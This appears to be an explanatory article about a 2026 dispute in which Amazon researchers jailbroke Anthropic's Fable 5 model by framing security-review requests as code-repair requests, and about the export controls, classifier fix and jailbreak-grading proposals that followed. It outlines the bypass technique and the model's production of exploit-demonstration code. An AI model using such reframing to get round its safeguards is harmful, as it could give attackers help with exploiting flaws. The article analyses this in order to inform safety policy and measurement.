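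*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. A letter imposing export controls arrived just after 5 p.m.

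Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality. The controls applied inside the United States as well as abroad, so they covered some of Anthropic's own employees.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, made the government's case on social media. According to *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, he wrote that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks argued that Anthropic could hardly call a jailbreak minor when it had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon.

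An official in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the harm in the demonstration matters less than how powerful the model is, because someone who gets past the safeguards once may do so again and obtain something more harmful.

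The two sides also disagreed about who had been warned. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway, but the company said the government had explicitly approved the release. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, officials described the controls as a last resort.

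### The security experts' objection

Katie Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the order would hurt defenders and do nothing to slow attackers. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. By her account, the report didn't show Fable 5 finding an unknown flaw in software that people use. She argued that removing the behaviour would make the model worse at repairing code and checking the repair, which defenders do every day.

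About 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they described Anthropic's models as good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, and wrote that rival models, including a Chinese one, could review code in a similar way. Anthropic later tested this and found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws.

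Still, the request was also useful to attackers. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so, as Kahn points out, an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses. Amazon's researchers had also gone beyond repairs. Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, while Moussouris wrote of scripts that test the patches. Both may be describing the same thing, because one way to test a patch is to run the exploit against it.

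The critics have the better argument about the finding itself. If weaker models that anyone can use give the same help, the jailbreak adds almost nothing to what an attacker can do. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5. The government's concern about Mythos-level abilities was a good reason to investigate what else the method might unlock, but nothing public about the report shows that the method unlocked those abilities.

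Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in restoring its product, and from an expert it had chosen. Researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre provided a partial check. They tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

### How the ban ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, but by 16 June the talks had ended without agreement. According to Herrera and Nolan, the press reported that officials insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no one knows how to build. The government eventually settled for less. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that on 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote of "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on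 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, much as Moussouris had predicted when she wrote that any fix would weaken the model for defence. The 99 per cent figure covers only that technique, so we can infer little from it about other ways of asking for a repair.

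Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws when Anthropic tested them. The new classifier therefore does little to stop an attacker from getting this particular help. It is useful because it keeps suspicious requests away from Fable 5, which might go on to do things that Opus 4.8 can't. Moussouris was not satisfied, and titled her 2 July post "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

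### A bypass without much harm

Anthropic's later explanation confirms that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, because they got around safeguards that blocked this kind of work in Fable 5 as a precaution. Anthropic calls it a minor jailbreak because it only reached the safety margin. It distinguishes this from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and from a universal one.

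Because of safety margins, a count of jailbreaks can make the safer product look worse. Suppose two companies offer the same model. One blocks only requests to build an attack, while the other adds a safety margin by also blocking security reviews. If a user of the second product gets a review by asking for a repair, that counts as a jailbreak. A user of the first product can get the same information by asking for a review directly, which doesn't count as one.

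Scale AI avoids this problem by scoring the request and the reply separately. Its graders judge the request before they see the answer, because a harmless answer makes a prompt look innocent and a dangerous one makes it look malicious. They then judge how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. A working copy of ransomware brings the user closer than an explanation of it does, because the copy can lock a hospital's files. A working scanner is rated a medium-level finding if the user wanted to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target.

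That works when the request reveals its purpose. But an attacker who asks for a repair without mentioning that the code belongs to someone else sends the same text as a defender, so no classifier can separate them from that text alone. The developer needs to know something about the person, which is one reason to give a less restricted model such as Mythos 5 only to organisations the developer has checked.

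Anthropic has proposed a way of grading such cases, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people can find or obtain it

Amazon's finding would score very low on the first of these because other models could do the same, but high on the last because programmers constantly ask for repairs. Its overall grade would depend on how the framework combines the scores and who assigns them. A developer whose product is at risk has an obvious interest in a low grade, and the dispute in June suggests that officials may see the same evidence differently.

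### Missing failures and hidden successes

Attackers rarely report their failures. If 1,000 people each try a jailbreak that works 0.5 per cent of the time, and everyone who succeeds posts a screenshot, about five screenshots will appear. Ten people using a jailbreak that works half the time would also produce about five. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of screenshots how often a jailbreak works, and they will probably assume it works often.

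Some successful attacks are missing from the public record too. Criminals have good reason to keep a working method secret, and paid testers are often required to. When a company says that no universal jailbreak of its model is known, it can speak only for the attacks it has detected or been told about. Selection therefore makes common, minor failures look more frequent than they are, and it may leave out the most dangerous ones.

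People also share striking replies. A chatbot that swears or threatens the president makes a better screenshot than one that corrects a mistake in a dangerous procedure, though the correction could do far more harm. Researchers who automate their scoring can similarly misjudge how harmful a reply is. Angell and colleagues note that some studies count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing useful.

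These biases affect some conclusions more than others. One verified success is enough to show that a model can be broken, however many failures went unreported, so Davies's finding that his team broke every model it tried is secure. Estimating how often attacks succeed requires tests that record every attempt, including failures. Tests that give several models the same prompts, as Scale AI's did, are even more useful for comparing safeguards, because any quirks in the choice of prompts at least apply to every model. They can still mislead if one developer has trained its model on similar prompts and another hasn't.
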